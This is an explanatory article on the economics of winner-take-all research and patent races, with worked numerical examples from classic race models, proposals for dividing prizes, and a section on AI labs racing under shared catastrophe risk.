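# Winner-take-all dynamics in research races and patent races

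## What makes a research race winner-take-all

A research race is a contest in which several parties work towards the same discovery and coming first is worth more than coming second. The parties can be companies, university laboratories or lone inventors, and they may not know of one another until somebody finishes. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, for example, fought over the credit for calculus. When the prize is a legal right to exclude others from using an invention, the contest is a patent race. *Patent races* (Belleflamme, 2013) describes the usual case, in which two or more firms pursue the same new product or process and each chooses how much to spend on research, hoping to reach it and file for a patent before the others.

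A reward rule is winner-take-all if the first finisher gets the whole prize and the others get nothing. Economists care about the rule because it has opposing effects. A large prize can speed up discovery, and several firms with different ideas are more likely to solve a problem than one firm alone. But the losers have also spent money on a problem that another firm solved first, and Belleflamme considers this duplicated effort the main drawback of patent races.

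### Two prizes: patents and priority

A patent is an exclusive right to an invention and generally lasts 20 years from the filing date. During that time, nobody else may commercially make, use, import or sell the invention without the owner's consent. In exchange, the inventor must disclose how the invention works, clearly enough for a person with ordinary skill in the field to reproduce it. These general terms come from the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. National laws differ in the details.

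If two people make the same invention separately, virtually every country gives the patent to the one who files first. A rival who files even a day later gets no patent, according to WIPO's *How to Protect Inventions through Patents*. Article 60 of the European Patent Convention, reproduced in xepc.eu's *A.60 EPC Right to a European patent*, gives the right to the independent inventor with the earliest filing date, provided that the patent office has published that first application. The United States used to favour the first to invent, but switched to a first-inventor-to-file rule on March 16, 2013, according to the USPTO, the country's patent office. The winner of a patent race is therefore the first to file, who need not be the first to have made the invention work. Filing in haste is risky, however, because an applicant usually cannot make substantive changes to the description afterwards.

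Even so, the loser of a patent race can sometimes still profit from its work. Patents are territorial, so a rival may make and sell the invention in any country where the winner has no patent. The owner may also license the rival for a fee. Most patent offices publish applications 18 months after filing, and competitors can then study them and look for another solution to the same problem, a practice known as inventing around. How much a loser can recover this way depends on how many other solutions exist. Belleflamme notes that during the race itself, firms tend to try different approaches when good ideas are plentiful, so fewer of them pursue the same one.

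Scientists mostly race for priority, the credit for being the first to make a discovery known. Priority is often the only prize, because many countries refuse patents on scientific theories, mathematical methods and discoveries of natural substances. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) states the strict form of the priority rule, under which whoever is first gets the reward at the expense of everyone else working towards the same goal, no matter how close they came.

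In practice, scientific credit is less strictly winner-take-all. The biologists Vale and Hyman (2016), in *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, divide the process into two steps. The scientist first discloses the work on a definite date, in a journal or as a preprint (a paper posted online before other scientists have reviewed it). Other scientists then check the result, build on it and cite it. Reputation comes from this validation, which can take years. Apart from the committees that award a few prizes, science has no body that grants or refuses credit as a patent office grants or refuses a patent, so credit can come in degrees. Vale and Hyman cite many cases in which several groups share credit for a discovery although their papers appeared at different times. They add that the quality of the work also counts. Darwin and Alfred Wallace each thought of natural selection, but it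 became attached to Darwin's name because of the mass of evidence in *On the Origin of Species*, as Wallace himself accepted.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) relays an explanation from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David for why a scientific community would give the whole reward to the first team. Once a result is public, a team that arrives later cannot prove that it would have got there without help. The community may wish to reward everyone who was working in parallel, but it cannot tell them from imitators. This argument would be much weaker if the second team had a dated, confidential record of its work.

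A scientist who publishes quickly to secure priority may lose the right to a patent, because in many countries any public disclosure before filing means the invention no longer counts as new. Some countries allow a grace period, usually six to twelve months, for filing after publishing.

### The winner's share

How lopsided a race is can be put as a single number. The winner's share is the part of the total reward in a race that goes to the first finisher. If the winner earns W and the others together earn L, then

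winner's share = W / (W + L)

In a race between two parties, the winner's share of the reward ranges from one half, for an even split, to one, for winner-take-all. Economists already use this measure, which Stein (2024) calls the "winner share" in *Incentives in Science*.

If a patent shuts the loser out completely, L is zero and the winner's share is 1, whether the patent is worth a thousand dollars or a billion. In races to work out the structures of proteins, Hill and Stein found that the loser receives roughly 79 citations for every 100 that the winner receives, so the winner's share is 100/179, or about 56 percent. The 21 percent penalty may feel heavy to the losing team, but the two teams split the citations almost evenly.

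The winner's share affects behaviour because a racer's incentive to hurry is the difference between the rewards for first and second place. If the pot is 179, moving up from second to first is worth 21 when the winner's share is 56 percent and 179 when the winner takes all, more than eight times as much. With an even split it is worth nothing, so there is no reason to compete to be first.

Any figure for the winner's share depends on which reward is counted. Citations may be divided differently from jobs, grants or prizes. For a patent, the winner's share of 1 refers to the legal right. The winner's share of the money can be lower if the loser sells abroad or designs around the patent.

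### Three claims that share a name

Someone who calls a field winner-take-all may mean that the first finisher in a race takes all or nearly all of the reward, that the winner of one race is more likely to win the next, or that the winner captures most of the value that society gets from the discovery. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

An invented example shows the difference between them. Two firms, Alder and Birch, race to find a cheaper way of making fertiliser. The discovery is worth $100 million to society as a whole, including the two firms, and Alder finishes first. Here are three possible outcomes, in millions of dollars.

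| What happens after Alder wins | Alder earns | Birch earns | Everyone else gains | Winner's share | Alder's chance in the next race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder holds a patent but can charge only a little for the process | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 50% |
| Birch soon copies the process, but Alder has learned skills that help its next project | 6 | 5 | 89 | 55% | 80% |
| Both firms keep the process secret and hold their prices high | 55 | 40 | 5 | 58% | 50% |

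With the patent, Alder takes the whole reward, but it starts the next race even with Birch, and nine-tenths of the benefit goes to other people. When Birch copies, the two firms earn nearly the same and the public again does well, but Alder gains a head start. Under secrecy, Alder captures more than half of the discovery's value, but Birch also earns a great deal and has an even chance in the next race. The claims are logically connected in one way. A firm that captures more than half of the social value must also receive more than half of the reward, since the reward comes out of that value, but it may still receive much less than all of the reward.

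The share innovators actually capture is much closer to the first two rows than to the last. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value of innovation in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001, with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 3.3 percent. The share was small because innovators kept only about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that portion then shrank by about 20 percent a year as rivals imitated the innovation, patents expired and better products arrived.

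Nordhaus took the 20 percent from research on patent renewals rather than estimating it himself. He also counted only profits above a normal return on investment, and his estimate is an average over a whole economy, not what the winners of races earn. He noted that drug companies appear to keep a substantial fraction of the value of their new products. Still, the estimate is low enough to show that a firm can take the entire prize in its race and leave nearly all the benefit to its customers.

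Theorists have disagreed for decades about whether winning one race helps a firm win the next. Pollock (2008), in *The Economics of Knowledge*, reviews models in which the leading firm stays ahead and others in which a new entrant displaces each leader in turn.

### How a race runs

A party's hazard rate is its chance of making the discovery per unit of time, given that it has not yet done so. A laboratory with a steady hazard rate of 2 percent a month has a 2 percent chance in its first month and, if it is still searching, the same chance in its fortieth.

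A spillover is a gain that one party gets from another party's research. Spillovers happen through papers, published patents, and products that a rival can buy and take apart.

A time lead is the number of months before a follower reaches the level the leader has now. If Birch will not reach Alder's March level until September, Alder's time lead in March is six months.

A capability lead is how much better the leader's system is than the follower's at the same moment. If both firms start to improve twice as fast while the time lead stays at six months, the capability lead eventually doubles.

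### What artificial intelligence might change

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two questions about research races. The first is whether discovery becomes more winner-take-all when AI speeds up research. The second is whether a lead in automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI systems, grows, holds or fades.

In a single race, faster research tools could let one well-equipped party finish long before the rest, or they could bring in so many capable rivals that the runner-up finishes within days of the winner. It is unclear which effect is stronger. A smaller gap in time also might not divide the reward more evenly, since under a first-to-file rule, filing one day late is enough to lose all of it.

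With automated AI research, the winner of one race may have an advantage in the next, because it could use its better AI system to help build the successor. By contrast, a better way of making fertiliser does little to help a firm find the next one. Spillovers work against the AI leader's advantage, because followers can learn from what the leader publishes or sells.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these questions, each with different weaknesses. Economists use mathematical models to work out what follows from stated assumptions, but Pollock concludes that on many points the answer depends on the model. In laboratory experiments, volunteers race for modest sums under rules that the experimenter controls. These experiments are a good way to test whether people behave as a model predicts, but a poor guide to what a large company will do. Patents and company accounts record decisions made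 with real money. However, Belleflamme points out that firms file patents for many reasons besides racing, so it is hard to tell from these records who was racing whom. Researchers can sometimes use scientific databases to compare the winner and loser of the same race directly. Such comparisons work best in fields where a question has one right answer, and other fields may divide credit differently.

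The record of the AI companies is the most direct evidence, though it covers few firms over few years. There are only forecasting models for automated AI research that has not happened yet, and these depend on quantities that researchers can estimate only roughly, such as how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

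## Theory of a single race: speed, waste and how to divide the prize

In the standard model of a single research race, no lab can be ahead. Each lab picks a hazard rate, which is its chance of success at any moment given that it has not yet succeeded. If two labs pick the same rate, one that has failed for ten years is as likely to succeed tomorrow as one that started this morning. Economists call this race memoryless. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, points out that knowledge from past research therefore has no value in the race and cannot affect anybody's strategy. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, remarks that these are not properly models of races, because past effort matters in a real one. Later models add a leader and a follower, but the memoryless race is still the best place to begin because it isolates the question of how hard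 labs will work for a prize, and whether they will work too hard.

### What a place in the race is worth

Three papers established the model. Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) and Dasgupta and Stiglitz's *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (1980) assume that each lab pays for its whole research programme upfront. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) assumes instead that labs pay as they go and stop paying once somebody wins. Paying as you go is closer to how a lab pays salaries or rents computers.

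Suppose the winner gets a prize V and the losers get nothing. A lab with hazard rate h pays a running cost c(h) per unit of time. Its rivals have a total hazard rate of H, and r is the discount rate, the rate at which money loses value by arriving later. The lab's place in the race is then worth

U = (hV − c(h)) / (r + h + H)

The top of the fraction is the lab's expected net income per unit of time, which is h times V minus the cost of trying. Dividing by the bottom converts that stream of income into a present value. For example, at a discount rate of 5 percent, an income of $10 a year for ever is worth $10/0.05 = $200. Here the income also stops when any lab succeeds, which happens at the rate h + H, so we add that rate to the discount rate.

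How fast should the lab go? Working slightly faster raises its chance of collecting V, but it costs more and also brings the race to an end sooner. A lab that wins gives up its place in the race, which was worth U. Setting the derivative of U to zero gives the best response:

c′(h) = V − U

The lab speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the prize minus U, the value of still being in the race, which the lab gives up when it wins. If rivals work faster, H rises and U falls. The lab has less to lose from ending the race, so it works faster too.

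Firms may keep to one speed even when they are free to change it. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms change their effort over time and found that effort rises as the race goes on. Vickers traced much of that rise to the odd assumption that firms discount their costs but not the prize. When he discounted both and removed the race's final date, he got the same constant effort as Lee and Wilde. Effort stays constant because, if nobody has succeeded by next month, every lab will face exactly the problem it faces today.

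### Two labs and a prize of 1

A hypothetical example shows how large the waste can be. Suppose V = 1, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and the running cost is c(h) = h²/2, so going twice as fast costs four times as much per year.

Since c′(h) = h, the best response becomes h = 1 − U. Putting in the formula for U and rearranging gives

(1 − h)(0.1 + H) = h²/2

In a race between two identical labs, H equals h, so the equation becomes 1.5h² − 0.9h − 0.1 = 0. Its positive solution is h ≈ 0.70. Being in the race is worth about 0.30 to each lab and about 0.61 to the two together.

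If the labs plan jointly, they choose the common h that maximises their combined value, (2h − h²)/(0.1 + 2h). The maximum satisfies h² + 0.1h − 0.1 = 0, so h ≈ 0.27 and the combined value is about 0.73. A single lab with no rival would choose h ≈ 0.36 and earn 0.64.

| | Hazard rate of each lab, per year | Expected wait for the discovery | Discounted prize | Discounted spending | Combined value |
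|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 0.70 | 0.7 years | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Two labs with a joint plan | 0.27 | 1.9 years | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| One lab alone | 0.36 | 2.8 years | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Racing labs make the discovery more than a year earlier than labs with a joint plan, but they spend nearly three times as much, and the earlier date adds only 0.09 to the discounted value of the prize. The owners of the two labs would do better by closing one of them than by racing. Under a joint plan, running both labs is better than running one, because in this example two slow programmes cost less than one fast one.

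### Why the labs overspend

Suppose both labs begin with the joint plan and one considers breaking it. If its rival stays at 0.27, its best speed is about 0.57. Switching to that speed raises its own value from 0.36 to 0.43 and cuts its rival's from 0.36 to 0.25. The rival loses more than the lab gains because part of the lab's higher chance of winning is taken from the rival, and the lab has no reason to count that loss.

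But the rival will not stay at 0.27. When the first lab runs at 0.57, the rival does best by running at 0.67. The first lab then speeds up to 0.69, and the two settle at 0.70. In this example, most of the overspending comes from ignoring the rival's loss, and the rest comes from each lab responding to the other's speed.

This second effect depends on how labs pay. In Loury's model they pay everything at the start, so a lab cannot save money by ending the race early. More rivals lower its chance of winning, so each lab invests less as the number of labs grows. Lee and Wilde found that with a running cost, each lab invests more as rivals are added. In the example, going from two labs to three raises each lab's hazard rate from 0.70 to 0.81 if labs pay as they go, but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.46 if they make a single payment of h²/2 at the start. The labs' total hazard rate rises in both cases,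 so the discovery comes sooner.

Vickers warns against reading too much into the contrast, because spending is a single payment in one model and a yearly rate in the other. He cites Reinganum's point that a firm can spend more per year but less in total, since the race is shorter. In the example, adding a third lab lowers each lab's discounted spending from 0.16 to 0.13, even though each lab works faster.

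The claim that labs overspend still holds when the way they pay for research changes. Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than it should, and that too many firms enter when research has increasing returns at a small scale. Dasgupta and Stiglitz likewise found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the best level for society. They added that research in a market may move too fast and involve too little risk-taking.

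But Loury's result assumes that society gains exactly what the winner earns, and the public may well want the discovery sooner than the labs do. Suppose the discovery in the example is worth S to society, including the winner's prize of 1. The race is then better for society than the joint plan if S is more than about 2.4, and better than a single lab if S is more than about 1.2. Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value of innovation would put S far above both thresholds, although his figure is an average for a whole economy. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites research that puts the social return to innovation at about twice the private return. If S were also about twice the prize, the race and the joint plan would be nearly equal for society. The model therefore shows that racing is wasteful for the labs, but whether it is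 wasteful for society depends on S, which the model does not include.

### Faster tools for both labs, or for one

What happens if AI makes research faster? The calculations that follow apply the memoryless model and do not come from the published papers.

If two labs each have a hazard rate h, and AI multiplies both rates by a while effort stays fixed, each lab still wins half the time. The expected wait for the discovery falls from 1/(2h) to 1/(2ah). If the losing lab carried on, it would finish 1/(ah) after the winner on average, down from 1/h.

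If only one lab gets the tools, its hazard rate is ah while its rival's is h, and its chance of winning rises from one half to a/(1 + a). The gap between the two labs' finishing times hardly shrinks, because the slow lab usually comes second and works no faster than before. Here are the results for h = 0.5 a year and a tenfold speed-up.

| | Chance that the first lab wins | Expected gap between first and would-be second | Chance of a gap under one month |
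|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 24 months | 4% |
| AI for both labs | 50% | 2.4 months | 34% |
| AI for the first lab only | 91% | 22 months | 7% |

Predicting who wins when AI speeds up research requires knowing who has access to it. The finish is close if all competitors have equal access, but otherwise there is a favourite. The reward rule is the same in both cases, so a patent still gives the winner everything.

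Equal access to AI reduces what the winner contributes. If the loser would have made the same discovery anyway, the winner only brings it forward by the time between the two labs' discoveries. When both labs have AI, that time averages 2.4 months instead of two years, but the winner still receives the entire prize.

In practice, labs would adjust their effort when their tools improve. In the example with V = 1, suppose that AI doubles the hazard rate that a given amount of spending buys. The combined value of two labs with a joint plan would rise from 0.73 to 0.85. The combined value of two racing labs would rise only from 0.61 to 0.65, because each would nearly double its effort. Racing would lose them about two-thirds of the gain they could have had from AI. The exact fraction depends on the cost function, but in general a tool that lets labs work faster for the same spending also makes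 it cheaper to take the prize from a rival.

### Should the winner take all?

If giving the winner the whole prize makes labs work too hard, one remedy is to give part of it to the losers. Reinganum's model includes such a payment, which imitators receive as soon as another firm succeeds. She found that every firm's effort rises with the innovator's reward and falls with the imitators' reward.

The same change in the two-lab example shows that sharing can go too far. The total reward stays at 1 while the winner's share varies, and the loser receives the rest at the moment of discovery.

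| Winner's share | Hazard rate of each lab | Expected wait | Combined value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.15 | 3.3 years | 0.70 |
| 64% | 0.27 | 1.9 years | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.7 years | 0.61 |

The two labs do best when the winner gets about 64 percent of the prize. The loser then gets the other 36 percent, which is exactly what its place in the race was worth just before its rival won. Because the winner has to pay for the loss it causes, it no longer has a reason to ignore that loss. If the winner's share is below 64 percent, each lab free-rides on the other's work, and the discovery comes too late even for the labs. If the public values the discovery at more than the prize, the best winner's share is higher.

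Real patent law cannot split a fixed sum, so a more practical proposal is to let anyone who makes the invention independently use it, even if somebody else filed first. Stephen Maurer and Suzanne Scotchmer argued for this in *The Independent Invention Defence in Intellectual Property* (2002). In their account, the patent holder knows that a rival could enter by doing its own research, so it licenses the invention cheaply enough to make that research pointless. Customers pay less, and fewer firms waste money duplicating the work. The patent holder can still recover its costs, as long as inventing the thing a second time is not much cheaper than inventing it first. Carl Shapiro's *Prior User Rights* (2006) defends a narrower right, for firms that had already made the invention themselves when another firm sought the patent.

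Part of the attraction is that a second seller can reduce the loss from high prices by a much larger percentage than it reduces total profit. In a textbook market where the price is 1 minus the quantity sold and production costs nothing, a monopolist earns 0.25, and its high price destroys a further 0.125 of potential gains from trade. Two sellers that each choose how much to produce earn 0.22 between them and destroy only 0.056. Total profit falls by 11 percent, while the loss from high prices falls by more than half. The main objection arises because the first inventor's own profit also falls by more than half, from 0.25 to 0.11.

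Denicolò and Franzoni (2010), in *On the Winner-Take-All Principle in Innovation Races*, argue that a permissive rule may turn the race into a waiting game, because each firm would rather let the other go first if coming second pays well. The rule may also lead firms to spend money inventing something that already exists. In their model, which includes both effects, winner-take-all is better in a broad range of circumstances, especially in highly innovative industries.

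Waiting is a problem, but uncertainty limits it. Reinganum considered the extreme case in which innovator and imitator earn the same. If research were certain to succeed, every firm would prefer to imitate and no stable outcome would exist. When success is uncertain, firms still do research, because a firm that waits may find that nobody succeeds. An independent inventor must also do its own research, whereas Reinganum's imitators copy for free. Waiting is therefore the biggest problem when a second invention is much cheaper than the first, for instance because the first success has shown that the invention is possible.

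AI could strengthen both sides of this debate. If it speeds up all labs together, more losers will be within weeks of finishing when the winner does, which strengthens the case for giving them something. But if AI also makes it easy to reinvent something known to exist, waiting for a rival to invent it first becomes more attractive. A court would also find it harder to tell an independent inventor from a firm that used AI to reproduce what a rival had announced.

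### Secrecy, luck and crowded problems

The best division of a prize also depends on what the contestants know. *Contests for Experimentation* (2017), by Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu, studies races towards a discovery that may be impossible. A sponsor has a fixed prize and wants to maximise the chance of success. If the sponsor announces any success immediately, winner-take-all is best. But contestants who hear no announcement then know that all the others have failed so far, so they grow pessimistic and give up.

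The sponsor could keep successes secret until a deadline. Under winner-take-all, contestants may then worry that somebody has already won the prize. Dividing the prize equally among everyone who succeeds by the deadline removes that worry. Halac, Kartik and Liu found that secrecy and equal shares together can produce more innovation than a public winner-take-all contest, but neither does so alone. Prize sponsors can use this result because they can choose what to disclose. It is harder to apply to a patent race, in which the winner usually wants to announce its success.

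The best way to divide the prize also depends on the kind of luck involved. Mikhail Drugov and Dmitry Ryvkin's *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (2020) models contests in which a person's result is effort plus luck, and prizes depend on rank. When extreme luck is rare, giving everything to the winner draws out the most total effort. When luck is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are fairly common, first place goes mostly to whoever had a huge stroke of luck. A bit more effort then does little to win first place, but it still helps a contestant avoid the bottom. If luck follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed pattern, the best scheme rewards every rank except the last. The model ranks contestants by quality rather than by who finishes first, but it fits research fields where a few discoveries dwarf the rest.

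All these proposals concern how hard people work on a given problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani study which problem people choose, and find a distortion that dividing the prize does not correct. Their model has a fixed number of researchers, each of whom picks the problem with the highest expected reward. A researcher who joins a crowded problem adds little to the chance of solving it, but gets the same chance at the prize as everyone else working on it, mostly by reducing the chances of those already there.

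In their two-person example, one problem is worth 3 and the other 1, and there are two periods. In each period, a lone researcher solves a problem with probability 3/8, and two researchers working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. The expected total value of the problems solved is 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem, and 2.55 if they start on different problems and then both work on the most valuable one left. Yet neither researcher wants to start on the lesser problem, because each expects 1.25 when both start on the valuable one, and switching would reduce that to about 0.90.

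With many researchers and problems, the effect can be much larger. In a rough calculation in which researchers cannot move to a new problem, Hopenhayn and Squintani found that the best allocation produces up to about 20 percent more value than the market's. They think the losses could be far greater when researchers can move, because the market uses up the good problems too early and makes researchers switch too often.

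The "hot" problems need not be the most important ones, because easy or cheap problems attract crowds for the same reason. Splitting the prize equally would not move researchers to other problems, since each would expect the same reward as from an equal chance at the whole prize. Patents do not help either, because they give rights to solutions and nobody owns an unsolved problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest subsidizing neglected lines of research, for example through grants.

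### Races in which the labs share a danger

In the models discussed so far, the worst that can happen to a lab is to lose the race. Some recent models of AI development add a disaster that would destroy the winner along with everyone else. This shared danger makes labs more careful to some extent, but each lab bears only part of the risk it creates, while it keeps all of the advantage it gains by hurrying.

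Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this conflict in a model of three AI labs. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It always spends 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three.

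If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier makes a lab more likely to win it. The contest is far from winner-take-all, because a lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins only 55 percent of the time, and every lab also has a business that survives if it loses.

Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must improve safety for labs to accept it. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint value, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by at least 0.25 percentage points, which offsets the value lost by waiting. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points. Of this, 0.25 offsets the value lost by waiting, 0.5 comes from ignoring the danger to the other two labs, and 7.5 comes from the fear of losing ground in the race.

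| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The headline comparison is 18 months against 69, but only the 69 months is a result of the model, and it depends on the other assumptions. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs, which Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that they choose to do so. The model therefore cannot be evidence that labs race this fast.

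These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If delay produced no safety knowledge, even a common rule would not slow the labs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead of 75, the gap in risk between racing and the common rule would shrink from 69 percentage points to 21. If the race at full speed took less than about 13 months, no strength of contest would make the assumed 50 percent an equilibrium. The common rule also serves only the labs. It leaves out what customers would gain from better AI and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

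The share of the extra risk that Gan attributes to the contest is also uncertain. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk if it is removed before the neglect of other labs' danger, but 39 percent if it is removed after. The two causes multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the extra risk between them. The average over the two orders is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent with the lower chance of catastrophe.

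The comparisons between policies are more informative than the dates. If only one lab adopts the common rule's slow pace, its rivals slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction it would get if the rule bound every lab. Doubling the strength of the contest pushes all three labs to maximum speed. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead by working faster. Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

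Gan's labs consider their rivals' pace when they choose their own, but then keep that pace for the whole race. Two other theoretical papers, each with two firms, let the firms react to each other during the race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that advance until they decide to stop for good. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, competing firms take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but never beyond a definite limit. If they find out too slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes a possible equilibrium, and it becomes the only one if the firms also have little trust in each other's rationality. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the same economists let firms slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate. In the main type of equilibrium they study, firms race when the danger is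 low, may either race or hold back when it is intermediate, and hold back when it is high. A delay before a rival can see a lab's internal systems makes restraint harder to sustain, because a lab that stops holding back can build a larger lead before the rival reacts.

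## Theory of leads: when the party ahead pulls away and when it is caught

Many research projects have stages, and a lab that has finished one is closer to the prize than a rival that has not. Past research therefore affects a lab's chance of winning, and one lab can be ahead of another, unlike in the memoryless race.

Suppose that Alder and Birch must each find a promising drug compound and then turn it into a working treatment. Alder has its compound and Birch does not. If they work at the same rate, each is equally likely to have the next success. Half the time it is Alder's, and Alder wins. Otherwise Birch draws level and the two have even chances from there. Alder therefore wins with probability

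1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

If Alder works at twice Birch's rate until Birch draws level, and at the same rate after that, Alder's chance of winning rises to 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. If Birch instead works at double rate until it draws level, Alder still wins two times in three, so a follower can work faster than the leader and still be more likely to lose.

Which of them will work harder depends on what each would gain from one more success. Take again two labs with a prize of 1, a discount rate of 10 percent and a running cost of h²/2, but require two successes instead of one. Once both labs have finished the first stage, they are back in the one-stage race, where each runs at 0.70 and its place is worth 0.30. While Alder is ahead, let A and B be the values of the two labs' places, and a and b their hazard rates. Then

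0.1A = a(1 − A) − a²/2 − b(A − 0.30)

0.1B = b(0.30 − B) − b²/2 − aB

The left side is the interest on the value of a lab's position in the race. The right side is the return on that position, which is the expected gain from the lab's own success minus its running cost and the expected loss from its rival's success. The best speeds are a = 1 − A and b = 0.30 − B, so each lab's speed equals its gain from succeeding.

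| Position | Hazard rates, per year | Value of each place | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have two stages left | 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 50% and 50% |
| Alder has one left, Birch two | 0.47 and 0.25 | 0.53 and 0.05 | 83% and 17% |
| Both have one stage left | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 50% and 50% |

Alder works almost twice as hard as Birch, which brings its chance of winning close to 5/6. A success would raise the value of Alder's place from 0.53 to 1, but Birch's only from 0.05 to 0.30, because Birch would only draw level and still face a high-effort race. The numbers depend on the cost function, but Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same ordering in their own two-stage race. The leader works harder than the follower, and both increase their effort if the follower draws level. This tendency for the leader to pull further ahead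 is called increasing dominance.

### Why a tiny lead can end a race

Birch keeps trying in that example, but a follower may instead quit at once, however small the gap. This is an extreme form of pre-emption, in which a leader's advantage makes rivals give up before the race is over. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows when it occurs. In the paper's simplest model, a firm either stays in the race or quits for good, and its hazard rate rises with the time it has spent on research. One firm alone would make a profit, but two firms that both stayed until the discovery would lose money.

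In a hypothetical example, each lab needs four years of preparation before it can succeed, and its hazard rate of success is then 0.5 a year. Research costs 10 a year throughout, the prize is 80, and there is no discounting. Once a lab has finished preparing, its expected profit from then on is 60 if it is alone and 30 if it has an equal rival. Preparation costs 40, so a lone lab expects to make 20 overall, while two labs that both stay in the race expect to lose 10 each.

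Now give Alder a head start of one month. The argument runs backwards from a later date:

1. When Alder has three years of preparation left, it still has 30 to spend. It expects slightly more than 30 in return even if Birch never quits, because it will finish preparing a month earlier. From then on, Alder will stay whatever Birch does.
2. At that moment Birch has slightly more than 30 to spend and expects slightly less than 30 in return. Since Alder is certain to stay, Birch quits.
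3. Alder can foresee this on the first day. Reaching the point where Birch quits will cost it 10, and its place will then be worth 60 − 30 = 30. So Alder will not quit early either.
4. Birch therefore has no hope of outlasting Alder, and it gives up at the start.

If both labs had stayed to the end, Birch would have won 48 percent of the time. It quits anyway because it can never become the favourite while Alder keeps working. Luck in the final discovery does not help Birch, since both labs are almost equally likely to benefit from it.

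Competition returns if the follower has some way of getting ahead, such as an intermediate stage in the race. Suppose the firms must make a preliminary invention, which both can see, before they can work on the patentable one. The less experienced firm may still make the preliminary invention first. Its hazard rate then jumps above its rival's, and the former leader may quit. This is leapfrogging, in which a follower passes the leader in one step without first drawing level. Fudenberg and colleagues found that, depending on the costs and the prize, the follower may quit at the start, stay until a fixed date, or stay unless the leader makes the preliminary invention too early.

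Delayed information also gives the follower a chance. In another version of the model, firms advance by one or two steps per period, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after the period ends. A follower two or more steps behind quits, because it would still be behind after advancing two steps. A follower one step behind may compete.

Suppose the prize is 10, one step costs 1, and two steps cost 3. Alder needs one more step and Birch needs two. If both finish in the same period, the firm with more total progress wins, and a tie gives each an even chance. If Birch knew that Alder would take one step, it would pay 3 to take two steps and have a 50 percent chance of winning 10. If Birch knew that Alder would take two, it would quit, but then Alder would be wasting money on the second step. Each firm therefore randomizes. Alder takes one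 step with probability 60 percent and two steps otherwise, while Birch quits with probability 60 percent and takes two steps otherwise. Birch ties 24 percent of the time and wins 12 percent of the time, and its expected profit is zero.

Halving the delay halves the largest lead at which a follower still competes. As the delay approaches zero, even a tiny lead is enough to deter the follower. Raising the prize makes a follower one step behind compete over a longer stretch of the race, but it does not affect a follower two steps behind. So if progress is visible and the leader can respond quickly, a bigger prize will not necessarily keep a race close. Fudenberg and colleagues add that a follower's position can have value if discovery is uncertain enough and the delay is long enough.

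### Safe leads, and followers who work harder

The labs in those examples differ only in their positions. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) lets two players also differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how efficiently they make progress. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and when competition does change its behaviour, the change occurs only in the first stage.

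Vickers explains that whether a lead is large enough to deter a rival therefore depends on how much the players value the prize, how patient they are and how efficient they are, as well as on their distance from the finish. An efficient lab that badly wants the prize may be the effective leader even if its rival has fewer steps left. Vickers and Harris also studied a race in which one player only wants to stop the other from winning, and found that this gives that player some strategic advantage.

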